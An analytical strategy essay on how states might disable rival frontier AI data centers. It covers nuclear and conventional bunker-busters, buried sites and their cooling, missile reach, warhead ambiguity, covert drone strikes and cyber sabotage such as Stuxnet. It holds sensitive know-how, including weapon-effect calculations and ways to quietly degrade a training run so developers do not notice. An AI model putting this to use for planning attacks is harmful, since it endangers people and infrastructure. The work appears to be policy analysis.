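A conventional penetrator has to get close to its target because its explosive charge is small compared with the mass of rock it has to break. How deep it gets depends heavily on the ground. The US National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), a study for Congress, calculated that a well-designed 2,700-kilogram penetrator hitting the ground at 500 meters per second would go 79 meters into silty clay but only 7.5 meters into medium-strength rock. The GBU-57 is about five times as heavy and should go deeper, but its published penetration depth of 60 meters is probably for ground softer than granite.

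A nuclear penetrator can crush tunnels far below it without going deeper than a conventional one. A nuclear explosion on the surface releases most of its energy into the air, but one a few meters down sends much more of its energy into the ground as a shock wave.

The size of this effect depends on the explosion's depth relative to its explosive power, or yield. Engineers use a scaled depth, *d* / *Y*^(1/3), where *d* is the depth in meters and *Y* is the yield in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). For a 300-kiloton weapon at 3 meters, the scaled depth is 3 / 300^(1/3), or about 0.45. The National Research Council estimates that the ground shock at this scaled depth is about 20 times as effective as if the same weapon had exploded on contact with the surface. The buried 300-kiloton weapon therefore does as much underground damage as a surface explosion of about 6 megatons.

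Smaller weapons gain about as much. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Earth-Penetrating Weapons* gives the example of a 10-kiloton weapon that, exploded one meter underground, does as much underground damage as a 200-kiloton explosion at the surface. Its scaled depth is about 0.46, almost the same as in the first example, so the multiplier is again 20. At five meters, the surface equivalent would rise only to 320 kilotons. Most of the benefit comes in the first few meters, which a weapon can reach even in hard rock.

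The study calculated how deep a target could be and still face a high probability of destruction:

| Nuclear weapon, exploded just below the surface | Approximate depth limit |
|---|---|
| Under 10 kilotons, delivered very accurately | 85 meters |
| 300 kilotons | 200 meters |
| 1 megaton | 300 meters |

Fordow's reported depth of 80 to 90 meters is close to the first limit, so the suggestion that a tactical nuclear weapon could destroy it fits these calculations. A nuclear weapon could do this because even a 10-kiloton one has about 900 times the explosive power of the GBU-57, which CSIS put at 11 tons of TNT.

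These limits are based on favorable conditions for the attacker. The study assumed that the weapon would reach its target and work, and that the attacker would know the target's position and layout, which it called unlikely in most real cases. The evidence on how tunnels respond to nuclear shocks came from only eight underground tests, only two of which were dedicated experiments on structures in granite.

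A state can also dig below the reach of nuclear weapons. The National Research Council reports that a few command centers and missile tunnels lie 500 or even 700 meters down. *Deeply Buried Facilities* (Sepp, 2000), a paper for the US Air War College, cites studies that considered sites under 2,000 feet (about 600 meters) of cover essentially invulnerable. Nuclear weapons therefore have an advantage over conventional ones only at depths from some tens of meters of rock to a few hundred.

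An attack within that range would also cause fallout. Containing a 300-kiloton explosion completely would require placing the weapon about 800 meters down and plugging the hole above it. In rock, a penetrator stops within meters of the surface, so the explosion throws radioactive debris into the air. The National Research Council calculated that an attack on a buried target in a remote area could cause from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of casualties, depending mainly on the yield and the wind. Near a city, the range was from thousands to more than a million. Deeper targets need larger yields, so if a rival digs deeper, an attack would kill more people.

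### The American weapons for buried targets

The United States already has a nuclear bomb for this purpose. The B61-11 is an older B61 rebuilt in the 1990s with a strengthened case so that it can enter the ground before exploding. TWZ's *New Nuclear Bunker Buster Bomb Plans Revealed* reports that fewer than 100 exist, with a maximum yield of somewhere between 340 and 400 kilotons. It adds that the military wanted the bomb largely because of a Russian command bunker under a mountain in the Urals. Engineers tested it without a nuclear explosion by dropping it into hard and frozen soil.

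A newer version, the B61-13, relies on a guided tail and a high yield rather than penetration. The first one came off the production line in May 2025. The government describes it as an option against "certain harder and large-area military targets". An official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds American nuclear weapons, called it an intermediate answer to the problem of deeply buried sites.

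The longer-term answer may be a weapon provisionally named the Nuclear Deterrent System-Air-delivered. The government's fiscal year 2027 budget request includes $99.8 million for a new line called Future Programs, which would pay for early work on this weapon and for assessments for two other projects. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, thinks the weapon is probably a modern bunker buster. An NNSA spokesperson told TWZ that the weapon would ensure that adversaries could not put their most valued assets beyond the reach of American nuclear forces.

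*U.S. Congress Funds Nuclear Bunker-Buster Prototype* (Liang, 2026) reports that Congress authorized $57 million in 2026 for an Air Force prototype of a nuclear bunker-buster, after $39 million the year before. The Air Force has already gone further than it did with the last such program, the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, which ended by 2005 because of opposition in Congress. In April 2026, the head of the NNSA, Brandon Williams, said the agency was studying better options against buried targets (Williams, 2026, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*).

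This spending shows that American planners believe conventional bombs can't destroy some targets. The targets they mention are command bunkers, missile sites and other military facilities. A buried data center that a government considered vital to its survival could presumably be added to the list, but no one has built one yet.

### Could a frontier data center go underground?

Underground data centers already exist. The Swedish internet company Bahnhof runs a small one called Pionen in a former civil defense bunker in Stockholm, under about 30 meters of granite. A much larger one, Lefdal Mine Datacenter, has about 120,000 square meters of space in a former mine on the Norwegian coast. It uses cold fjord water for cooling and houses Norway's national supercomputer, Olivia. Lefdal shows that large computers can work well underground, at least where a mine and plenty of cold water are already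 available.

Burying a frontier site would be a much bigger undertaking than building Fordow. Fordow has 54,000 square feet of floor space, about half that of an average data center, and a frontier data center is larger still. The builders could not put it all in one wide hall, because wider caverns are weaker. Sepp cites a study that recommended chambers no more than 40 feet wide for very deep sites. At that width, 100,000 square feet on one level would take nearly half a mile of chamber, and a million square feet would take almost five miles. Stacking the racks on several floors would shorten the chambers considerably.

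Digging on that scale is possible. Sepp reports that machines can bore a tunnel six meters across at up to 200 meters a day. But digging is only part of the work. Iran broke ground at Pickaxe Mountain in 2020, and six years later the site still seemed unready for its likely purpose. A richer country without sanctions could probably go faster, though it would be building something larger.

Delay could matter as much as the cost of excavation. Scaled up to a one-gigawatt site, the Carnegie Endowment's estimate for a 100-megawatt site implies that each year of delay would cost the owner more than $5 billion. If building underground took three extra years, the delay would cost more than $15 billion, excluding the tunnels. This is a crude extrapolation, and it leaves out the advantage rivals would gain by training models above ground in the meantime.

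Heat is the biggest difference from Fordow. Centrifuges use little electricity, so an enrichment plant can get by with modest ventilation. A one-gigawatt data center has to get rid of nearly a gigawatt of heat, and rock conducts heat too slowly to carry it away. Suppose that water does the cooling and warms by 10°C as it passes through the site. The flow it needs is the heat divided by the water's heat capacity and the rise in temperature:

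1,000,000,000 watts / (4,186 joules per kilogram per degree × 10 degrees) ≈ 24,000 kilograms per second.

That is 24 tonnes of water every second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. The operator could cool and reuse the water, but the heat would still have to go into the air, a river or the sea. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that size and heat make AI data centers hard to bury. A country could put the chips under a mountain, but much of the cooling system would have to be outside the mountain or connected to the outside. Model weights would be much easier to bury, since a small vault could hold many copies and would need hardly any power.

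### Shutting down a buried site from outside

An attacker might not need to reach the chips. Military planners use the term "functional kill" for putting a buried site out of action without destroying it, by attacking the systems it depends on, most obviously power, communications and ventilation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Threats Go Deep* describes this as taking a site offline "for a period of time but not forever".

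This can be difficult against a military bunker. Sepp points out that a bunker probably has its own generators, so cutting the main power supply may not be enough. Sepp adds that an attacker trying to seal a site may not know about every opening. The National Research Council notes that the more heavily hardened bunkers usually have backup systems for power, air and communications.

A buried frontier data center would have more trouble providing such spares. A few diesel generators can keep a command post running, but a gigawatt of backup power would take a large power station, which would need fuel and air. A nuclear reactor could be built underground with the data center. But a typical reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so a one-gigawatt reactor and the computers it powered would together have to shed about three gigawatts of heat. That would make the site even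 more dependent on its links to the surface.

Closing the entrances, as the United States did at Isfahan, would not necessarily stop a data center. An enrichment plant needs uranium brought in and the product taken out, whereas a data center receives and sends its work through cables. If the power and cooling still worked, the computers could keep running until too many parts failed and nobody could bring in replacements. An attacker who wanted to stop a training run quickly would have to interrupt the electricity, the cooling or the data connections.

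If the attacker managed that, the site would stop but the chips would probably survive. The owner could dig its way in and repair the site, or take the chips elsewhere, as Yandex did. Any estimate of how long this would take is a guess. Manner estimated six months to a year for Fordow, but the bombs there were supposed to wreck the plant's machinery. Damage only to surface equipment might take less time to repair, unless the attacker kept striking. CSIS considers repeated bombing an unsustainable way to stop even Iran's nuclear program.

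A nuclear penetrator could destroy chips buried too deep for conventional weapons to reach. Suppose an attacker needs a two-year delay, most of the rival's best chips are in one site 150 meters underground, and a conventional attack would stop the site for six months. If the attacker could not strike again, *p* conventional would be close to zero. A nuclear weapon that collapsed the halls would destroy the chips, and the rival might well need two years to replace them. The nuclear advantage would be greatest for an attacker without a conventional bomb like the GBU-57. CSIS notes that before the strike on Fordow, only the United States reportedly had conventional weapons that could badly damage the plant.

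But this case needs several things to be true at once. The rival must have spent years burying its main site and put most of its chips there instead of dividing them among several places. The site must be too deep for conventional bombs but shallow enough for nuclear ones, and the attacker must be unable to keep the site's power and cooling out of action. At a depth of 150 meters, a weapon of under 10 kilotons would probably not be enough, so the attacker would need a much larger one, with the resulting fallout. The United States chose conventional bombs even against Iran, which could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States could each respond to a nuclear strike in kind.

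## Could a rival reach data centers deep inside another great power without nuclear missiles?

A frontier data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia may be no better fortified than the sites hit in 2026, but distance and air defenses can still protect it.

*p* conventional is the chance that enough conventional weapons reach the site multiplied by the chance that they disable it once they arrive. Suppose a state's conventional weapons have a 0.2 chance of arriving and a 0.9 chance of disabling the site if they do. Then *p* conventional is 0.18. If the state's nuclear missiles have a 0.95 chance of arriving and are certain to destroy the site if they do, the gap is 0.77, even though the building is no stronger than a warehouse. Most of that gap comes from the missile rather than the nuclear warhead. If the state had conventional missiles that were equally likely to arrive, *p* conventional would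 be 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, and the gap would fall to about 0.1.

### The United States against inland China

The United States can strike farther with conventional weapons than any other country. The B-2s that bombed Fordow flew from Missouri to Iran and back, refueling in the air. The United States could attack an ordinary data center with much lighter weapons than the 30,000-pound bombs used on Fordow. Its ships and submarines carry Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can fly about 1,600 kilometers.

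China's size makes it difficult to reach its inland data centers with conventional missiles. Since 2022 the Chinese government has steered new data centers toward interior provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper, and some are around 1,000 kilometers from the sea. To hit those with Tomahawks, a ship would have to come within a few hundred kilometers of the coast. The US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) estimates that Chinese strikes would probably be effective up to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (2,800 to 3,700 kilometers) from the mainland, a zone that includes the American bases in Japan and on Guam. Chinese radars can probably also detect ships and aircraft far out in the western Pacific, so an American force might lose surprise before it fired.

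Stealth bombers have a better chance of getting close unnoticed, but the United States has fewer than 20 B-2s and is still building up its fleet of their successor, the B-21. Israel had spent more than a week destroying Iran's air defenses before the B-2s arrived. China has far more radars, fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and all of them would be intact at the start of a surprise attack. American missile stocks are another constraint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) describes the arsenal as too depleted to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Any cruise missiles fired at data centers would be unavailable for the war that might follow.

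The United States could probably hit a few sites deep inside China by surprise, but to hit many of them repeatedly, it would have to fight through China's air defenses. Bombers carrying nuclear bombs would face the same defenses. Long-range ballistic missiles avoid most of those defenses, but the United States arms all of its intercontinental ones with nuclear warheads.

### China against the continental United States

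China's rocket force has the world's largest arsenal of ballistic missiles, according to TWZ's *China’s Growing Regional Ballistic Missile Arsenal*, but most of them are for a war over Taiwan or elsewhere in the western Pacific. The Department of War lists these maximum ranges for the conventional weapons that can attack targets on land:

| Chinese weapon | Maximum range |
|---|---|
| DF-17 and DF-21 ballistic missiles | 1,500–2,000 km |
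| DF-26 ballistic missile | 3,000–4,000 km |
| H-6 bomber with land-attack missiles (including the bomber's own flight) | 4,000–5,500 km |
| DF-27 ballistic missile | 5,000–8,000 km |

Of these, only the DF-27 can reach the continental United States from China. Erickson (2025), in *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM*, calls China the first country publicly assessed to have a conventionally armed intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in service. The missile's maximum range of 8,000 kilometers covers Alaska, Hawaii and, from the nearest corner of China, the Pacific Northwest and northern California. Texas and Virginia, where American companies have built many large data centers, are more than 9,000 kilometers away.

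The DF-27 is probably accurate enough to hit a data center within its range. One version is meant to hit ships at sea, which are smaller than data centers and can move. American missile defenses would struggle to stop a large salvo. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the American stock at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success. If the shots are independent, firing four at every incoming missile would stop each one about 96 percent of the time, but the interceptors would run out after 11 missiles. Erickson notes that China's newer missiles can also maneuver and fly lower than ordinary ballistic warheads, which makes them harder to intercept.

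China's other conventional options look weaker. In July 2024 Chinese and Russian bombers patrolled together near Alaska for the first time, and American and Canadian fighters intercepted them. An H-6 bomber flying from China could not get within range of the lower 48 states without refueling or using another country's airfields. Submarines could carry cruise missiles across the Pacific, and the Pentagon predicted in earlier reports that China would gain this ability, but the submarines would have to get past American anti-submarine forces.

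China's nuclear missiles can reach data centers deep inside the United States. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 600 warheads. In September 2024, China test-fired an unarmed ICBM of a type built to carry nuclear warheads about 11,000 kilometers into the Pacific, farther than the distance from China to Texas or Virginia. The only Chinese missiles that can reach much of the United States are therefore still nuclear ones.

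This limit may not last. Erickson cites a prediction in a 2020 Chinese military textbook that conventional missiles with global reach would become important to major powers. Less than five years later, China had a conventional ICBM in service. A version with a few thousand kilometers more range would cover the rest of the United States.

### Russia, North Korea and other nuclear states

Russia is better able than China to strike North America with conventional weapons. Its heavy bombers can launch Kh-101 cruise missiles from thousands of kilometers away, and its newest attack submarines also carry cruise missiles. American commanders have warned Congress for years that these weapons could hit targets in the United States and Canada. But Russia has fired large numbers of the same missiles at Ukraine, which leaves fewer for anything else. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than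 China to attack American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete.

North Korea is the clearest case of a nuclear state with little conventional reach. It has tested ICBMs that could probably reach any part of the United States, but its conventional missiles are meant for targets in South Korea and Japan, and its bombers are Soviet designs from around 1950. It has no known conventional weapon that could hit a data center in Texas.

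North Korea could in principle put ordinary explosives on an ICBM, but accuracy would then be a problem. If half of a missile's warheads land within 200 meters of the aim point, only about 16 percent would land within 100 meters, under the usual assumptions about how shots scatter. A conventional warhead that misses by 200 meters may do little to a large building, while a nuclear warhead would still destroy it at that distance.

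Few states are in North Korea's position. Pakistan and India have no missiles that can reach the United States. Britain and France have nuclear missiles that can, but they are American allies. India does have nuclear missiles that can reach all of China, but its conventional weapons would have difficulty reaching much of the interior.

### When a conventional missile looks like a nuclear one

China could also try putting conventional warheads on its DF-41 and DF-5B missiles, which could reach sites across the United States. Delaney thinks the Americans might mistake these missiles for nuclear ones, a problem called warhead ambiguity. Satellites can detect the heat of a launch and radars can track the missile, but neither can show whether its warhead is nuclear. The defender has perhaps half an hour to decide how to respond.

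When a defender cannot tell whether incoming missiles carry conventional or nuclear warheads, a conventional attack becomes closer to being as risky for the attacker as a nuclear one. This perversely gives the attacker a reason to prefer nuclear warheads. The effect is strongest while the missiles are in the air. If the defender waits for them to land, it will learn that they were conventional, and a nuclear attack will again be much riskier than a conventional one.

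A conventional DF-27 could still be mistaken for a nuclear missile. The Pentagon said in its 2024 report that the DF-27 might have a nuclear version, and Erickson warns that missile families with both nuclear and conventional warheads could cause misreadings in a crisis. The shorter-range DF-26 is ambiguous even before launch, because its crews can swap one kind of warhead for the other. In a report quoted by the Washington Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that mixing the two "raises the potential for inadvertent escalation during a conflict".

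In 2006 the Bush administration proposed replacing the nuclear warheads on two of the 24 Trident missiles aboard each ballistic missile submarine with conventional ones, so that the United States could hit a terrorist meeting or a missile launcher anywhere on Earth within about an hour. The proposal was part of a wider effort called conventional prompt global strike. Congress refused to pay for deploying the modified Tridents, largely because Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack.

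The Pentagon then turned to boost-glide weapons, which are launched by rocket and then glide through the upper atmosphere. Their flight paths differ from those of nuclear ballistic missiles, so it hoped nobody would confuse the two. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, in *Silver Bullet?* (2013), argued that the debate had focused too narrowly on warhead ambiguity. A glider can turn, so countries along its path may not know which of them it is heading for, a problem Acton called destination ambiguity. A country might also think an attacker was targeting its nuclear forces when the attacker meant to hit something else nearby.

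These problems also apply to a strike on data centers. An American officer watching a glider approach the West Coast could not be sure whether it would hit a data center or a nuclear base. Acton thought governments could reduce such risks by exchanging information, notifying each other of launches and allowing inspections. The United States eventually developed missiles with ranges of roughly 3,000 kilometers. It would have to launch them from fairly near China, so they are not the global weapon officials first had in mind.

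An attacker could reduce warhead ambiguity by announcing the strike. When Russia fired its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, without a nuclear warhead, the Kremlin said it had sent the United States an automatic warning 30 minutes earlier. Such a warning would ruin an attack on a mobile target, but a data center cannot move, so the attacker would lose less by giving notice, and the staff could leave. The staff could also use the time to copy model weights to another site. The defender might not believe the warning, since a state planning a nuclear strike could send the same one.

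A salvo big enough to hit dozens of sites would also look much more like the start of a nuclear war than one or two missiles would. A government with nuclear missiles on submarines can wait to see what one or two incoming missiles do, because they could not destroy its ability to retaliate. China would face the same problem if the United States fired conventional ballistic missiles at it. The Department of War reports that Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. China is developing this system so that it can launch its own missiles before the incoming ones explode.

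### Attacks from inside the country

An attacker who already has weapons inside the target country does not need long-range missiles. Ukraine and Israel both did this in June 2025.

On 1 June Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. They hit aircraft at four bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, including heavy bombers. American officials told Reuters that about 20 had been hit and about ten destroyed. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation took just over 18 months from the start of planning. A fifth base was not hit, apparently because the truck sent there caught fire before launching its drones.

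Israel opened its war against Iran on 13 June with a similar attack. Agents of its intelligence service, the Mossad, launched explosive drones from inside Iran at missile launchers near Tehran and used other smuggled weapons against air defenses. Israel did not publish the number of drones. ProPublica later reported that about 70 agents took part on the ground. A former intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the Mossad and the Israeli military had spent at least three years preparing.

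The two operations are good evidence that distance and air defenses do not always protect even military targets. Russia's commanders expected their bombers to be out of reach where they were, and a data center company has less experience than an air force in guarding against attack. These attacks also do not involve firing missiles across an ocean, which avoids ambiguity about whether a warhead is nuclear.

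Ukraine's drone strikes on parked bombers are weaker evidence about a campaign against AI sites. A parked bomber is fragile and full of fuel, so a small charge in the right place can destroy it. Even so, Ukraine used about six drones for each aircraft it hit, by the American estimate. A frontier data center can cover many acres, and a small drone carries far less explosive than the drones and missiles that hit the Amazon and Yandex sites. A small drone might well cause an outage, but destroying most of the chips would probably take many more drones or heavier weapons.

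Secrecy also gets harder to keep as the number of targets rises. Suppose each team has a 2 percent chance of being caught before the attack, and that one arrest exposes the whole operation. The plan would stay secret about 90 percent of the time with five teams, but only about 55 percent with 30. Real teams are not independent, and a careful planner would keep them from knowing about one another. But preparing at a few dozen guarded sites for a year or more would give the police many chances to notice something.

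An attacker could probably surprise the owners this way only once. Afterward, they would search nearby vehicles, watch the surroundings and install defenses against drones. To prevent rebuilding, the attacker would need another way to strike the same sites.

Ukraine and Israel also had unusual advantages. Many Ukrainians speak Russian and know Russia well, and the Mossad had spent decades recruiting people in Iran. China would probably find it easier to place people and equipment in the United States than the United States would in China, where surveillance is much tighter. Between 2010 and 2012, China reportedly broke up much of the CIA's network in the country, killing or imprisoning more than a dozen sources. China's easier access partly offsets the American advantage in bombers.

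### When distance leaves only a nuclear threat

Distance is a better argument for nuclear weapons than hardness, because some frontier data centers are already far from any rival, while none are buried. A state might have nuclear ICBMs but few conventional weapons that can cross an ocean and no agents in the right places. If it learned that a rival's AI had started to improve itself rapidly, and expected to be powerless within months, it would not have time to develop a new missile or spend 18 months smuggling in drones. A nuclear threat might then be the only quick way to make the rival stop, even if the state's leaders hoped never to carry it out. North Korea fits this description best. China fits it partly, because the DF-27 cannot reach some American sites.

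Cyberattacks are the most obvious alternative to nuclear missiles for a state with weak conventional reach, because distance hardly affects them. The Department of War reports that Chinese hackers have broken into American critical infrastructure in a campaign known as Volt Typhoon. It estimates that China could at least cause local disruptions lasting days to weeks, for example to a gas pipeline. North Korea has less to spend, but its hackers crippled Sony Pictures' computers in 2014, and the United States and Britain blamed it for WannaCry, an attack that spread to about 150 countries in 2017.

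Whether a disruption of days or weeks would be enough depends on how long a delay the rival wants. It would be much shorter than the six months in Delaney's definition of a damaging attack. But the Pentagon's estimate is a minimum and covers infrastructure in general, so it is weak evidence of how long a determined attacker could keep an AI project from working.

The scenario's assumption that time would be short is also questionable. A government that fears superintelligence enough to consider nuclear war has a strong reason to prepare less drastic options years ahead. China could build longer-range conventional missiles or place agents near American sites, and it can already reach the chip factories in Taiwan with short-range missiles. Russia could hold some of its cruise missiles in reserve. Either country would have to see the danger very late, or lose several other options at once, to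 be left with only a nuclear threat.

North Korea has fewer ways to prepare. It cannot afford a fleet of long-range bombers, and it has few of the commercial and personal ties that help an intelligence service work in the United States. It does have some access, since American prosecutors have charged North Koreans with using false identities to get remote jobs at American technology companies. If hacking and insiders failed, nuclear missiles could be its only remaining means of reaching an American AI site. But it would be using them to save its government from a future danger, and a nuclear attack on the United States would probably bring that government down much sooner.

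## What can cyber sabotage do that bombs cannot, and where does it fall short?

A state that buried its main AI site would still face hackers and disloyal insiders, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Cyber sabotage can also do damage that explosives can't, such as spoiling a model without its developers noticing. But victims can often undo the damage within hours or days.

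An attacker could use computer intrusion to quietly degrade a training run, openly interrupt a site's operations or destroy stored work. The choice largely determines how visible the attack is, whether the victim can reverse it and how easily anyone can trace it.

### Quietly degrading a training run

Training a frontier model can take months, which gives hackers or insiders time to tamper with the data or the model. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training is unpredictable even without interference, so developers might blame a poor result on bad luck or their own mistakes. This kind of sabotage is the hardest to detect. It is also the hardest to trace, because a developer that doesn't suspect an attack has no reason to look for an attacker.

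Whether developers can reverse the damage depends on when they notice it. They save copies of a model at intervals during training and can go back to the last copy they trust. The delay is roughly the training time since that copy plus the time it takes to find the fault. If sabotage begins one month into a four-month run, developers who notice after a week lose little more than that week, while those who notice only at the end lose three months plus the time it takes to investigate.

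The attacker wants the sabotage to stay hidden, but keeping it hidden limits the harm it can do. Developers test a model throughout training and compare the results with forecasts based on smaller models, so they would probably notice a large shortfall in performance. They might miss a small one, but a slightly weaker model may hardly delay the project.

### Stuxnet and the dispute over its effect

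The builders of Stuxnet, the best-known case of cyber sabotage, faced a similar trade-off. The United States and Israel reportedly created this malicious software to break centrifuges at Natanz, then Iran's main enrichment plant. Work began in 2006, according to SecurityWeek's *Author David Sanger Says President Obama Ordered Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, which draws on a book by Sanger, a New York Times journalist.

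The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes an early version of Stuxnet that was apparently active by late 2007. It could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying so many that the operators became suspicious, and it took over the monitoring system to hide the attack from them. The German security researcher Ralph Langner likewise concluded that Stuxnet's designers wanted it to work slowly rather than all at once.

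The clearest sign of damage came in late 2009 or early 2010, when Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, out of a peak of 8,692. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) linked the losses to Stuxnet, partly because speeds written into its code closely matched those of Iran's centrifuges. The link is an inference, because the paper could not confirm that Natanz had the equipment the code targeted. But Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that hostile software had caused problems for some centrifuges.

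Iran's centrifuges also broke often without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA said that as many as 10 percent could fail in a year, or nearly 900 at the plant's peak. Stuxnet therefore seems to have destroyed about as many machines as ordinary wear did in a bad year, and it did so more than three years after the work began.

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program range from nothing to two years. The Obama administration's internal estimate was 18 months to two years, according to The Irish Times' *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*. That figure comes from anonymous officials, some of whom had worked on the cyberattack program and had reason to think well of it. Albright and colleagues found that Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly while the centrifuges were breaking. In a follow-up report quoted by Iran Times, their institute concluded that Stuxnet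 had slowed the plant's expansion but not delayed the growth of the uranium stockpile. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argued that the attack may even have helped Iran.

Much of this dispute is about what Iran would have done without Stuxnet. The Cato Institute reports that the stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, so Stuxnet did not stop the program. But Barzashka concedes that the stockpile might have grown faster without it. Sanger told WGBH (2012) that nobody will ever know whether Iran would have built much better centrifuges if left alone.

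The loss may also have hurt Iran more than the share of machines destroyed suggests. The follow-up report estimated that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of that type, and it had already used up about 11,000, including those that had broken. An AI developer short of chips would be in a similar position if sabotage wrecked some of them, but not if it only spoiled a model. On the public evidence, Stuxnet probably set Iran back by months rather than two years.

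### Interrupting a site or cutting its power

The victim of an open attack notices at once, because computers stop working or the lights go out. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies. They had spent months inside the companies' networks, but engineers restored power everywhere within about six hours by going to the substations and switching it on by hand. The companies took much longer to repair their control systems. A year later, a second attack cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour.

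Ukraine blamed Russia for the 2015 attack within days, although the United States did not charge Russian military intelligence officers over the two attacks until 2020. An open attack is therefore easier to trace than a hidden one, particularly if the victim already has an obvious enemy, but gathering evidence for court can take years.

Six hours is about one seven-hundredth of Delaney's six-month standard. A more automated grid might take longer to recover, since its crews may be less able to run it by hand. But many data centers have backup power, and a training run can restart from its last saved copy. A power cut would have to last for weeks or happen repeatedly to delay a frontier project much.

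An attacker could cause a longer delay by using the interruption to break equipment. When a blackout hit Natanz in April 2021, Israeli media first reported a cyberattack, but later accounts described an explosion. In Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, Albright explains that power is easy to restore, but that a sudden cut can shake centrifuges to pieces because they need to slow down gradually. AI chips have no moving parts, so a sudden cut would probably destroy far fewer of them.

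### Destroying stored work

Hackers could also delete a developer's model weights, code and research records. A missile destroys the copies in one building, but hackers with enough access could delete every copy connected to the developer's network, including those at sites they could not locate. If they stole the weights first, they might end up with the only copy.

The developer would notice quickly and could recover if it had kept an offline copy. In June 2017, NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and wiped computers at the shipping company Maersk. Maersk lost nearly every copy of the records that controlled access to its network, but one survived by luck in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline before the attack. The company reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. The United States and Britain publicly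 blamed the Russian military about eight months after the attack.

Maersk recovered using data that happened to be offline. A frontier developer should be able to plan for this, since model weights are easy to store offline. Even if it lost every copy of the weights, its researchers would remember how they had trained the model and its chips would still work, so they could train it again, probably faster than the first time.

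### Why a government might still start with hacking

Cyber sabotage has substituted for bombing before. SecurityWeek reports that hawks in the Bush administration, including Vice President Dick Cheney, were urging a military strike on Iran when the Stuxnet program began. Stuxnet is not known to have killed anyone, and neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted to it.

Deniability can help the victim as well as the attacker, because a government that can play down an attack is under less pressure to answer it with force. After Stuxnet, President Ahmadinejad said that a limited number of Iran's centrifuges had been damaged, although Albright and colleagues thought inspection data pointed to much more serious disruption. Some American officials saw later cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco as Iran's reply. By contrast, when the United States bombed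 Fordow in 2025, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar two days later.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect some cyberattacks on AI projects to cause "minimal diplomatic fallout", and they advise developing more such options so that states don't have to resort to missiles. Delaney adds that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects would break with current practice.

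Cyber sabotage has a low *C* in the earlier arithmetic, so it can be the best choice even if it often fails. If *B* is again 100, a cyberattack with a 0.4 chance of success and a *C* of 5 is worth 0.4 × 100 − 5, or 35. A missile strike with a 0.9 chance of success and a *C* of 80 is worth 0.9 × 100 − 80, or 10. If there is time, the attacker can also try hacking first and keep the missiles for later. A nuclear weapon would therefore have to be worth more than either attack alone or the two in sequence.

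Cyber sabotage can still harm bystanders and risk escalation. Stuxnet escaped from Natanz and infected tens of thousands of computers in many countries. Sabotage that cuts power can kill hospital patients. The victim might also mistake an intrusion for an attack on its nuclear command systems.

Deniability also conflicts with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody starts a race. But a developer that blames a failed training run on its own mistakes will try again. To deter it, the attacker would have to reveal its role and give up some of the protection that made hacking attractive.

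### Losing access and not knowing what the attack achieved

Unlike a missile, a hacking method may not work a second time, because defenders who find an intruder can fix the weakness, replace passwords and disconnect important systems. Barzashka said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* that the Stuxnet attack had made Iran more careful and future cyberattacks on its nuclear sites harder.

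It is unclear how quickly the attackers lost access to Natanz. The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) reports that President Obama sped up the attacks even after the software escaped in the summer of 2010 and became public. It also reports that a new version took down 1,000 centrifuges soon after the escape. Albright and colleagues, using inspectors' reports, date the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges to several months before the escape. If both accounts describe the same centrifuges and the earlier date is right, there is little public evidence that the weapon kept working after it was exposed.

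Lost access matters most to an attacker who needs a long delay. If each successful attack costs the developer three weeks, but each attempt is only half as likely to succeed as the one before, then even an endless campaign that began with certain success would produce an expected delay of

3 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 6 weeks.

The disruptions would total 26 weeks only if each attempt were about 88 percent as likely to succeed as the last. These figures are invented, but they show why a state can't assume that several short disruptions will add up to a long one.

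Some of the delay from a cyberattack may come from the security measures that follow it. A developer that disconnects its systems slows down its own researchers, and checking every data set and saved model takes time.

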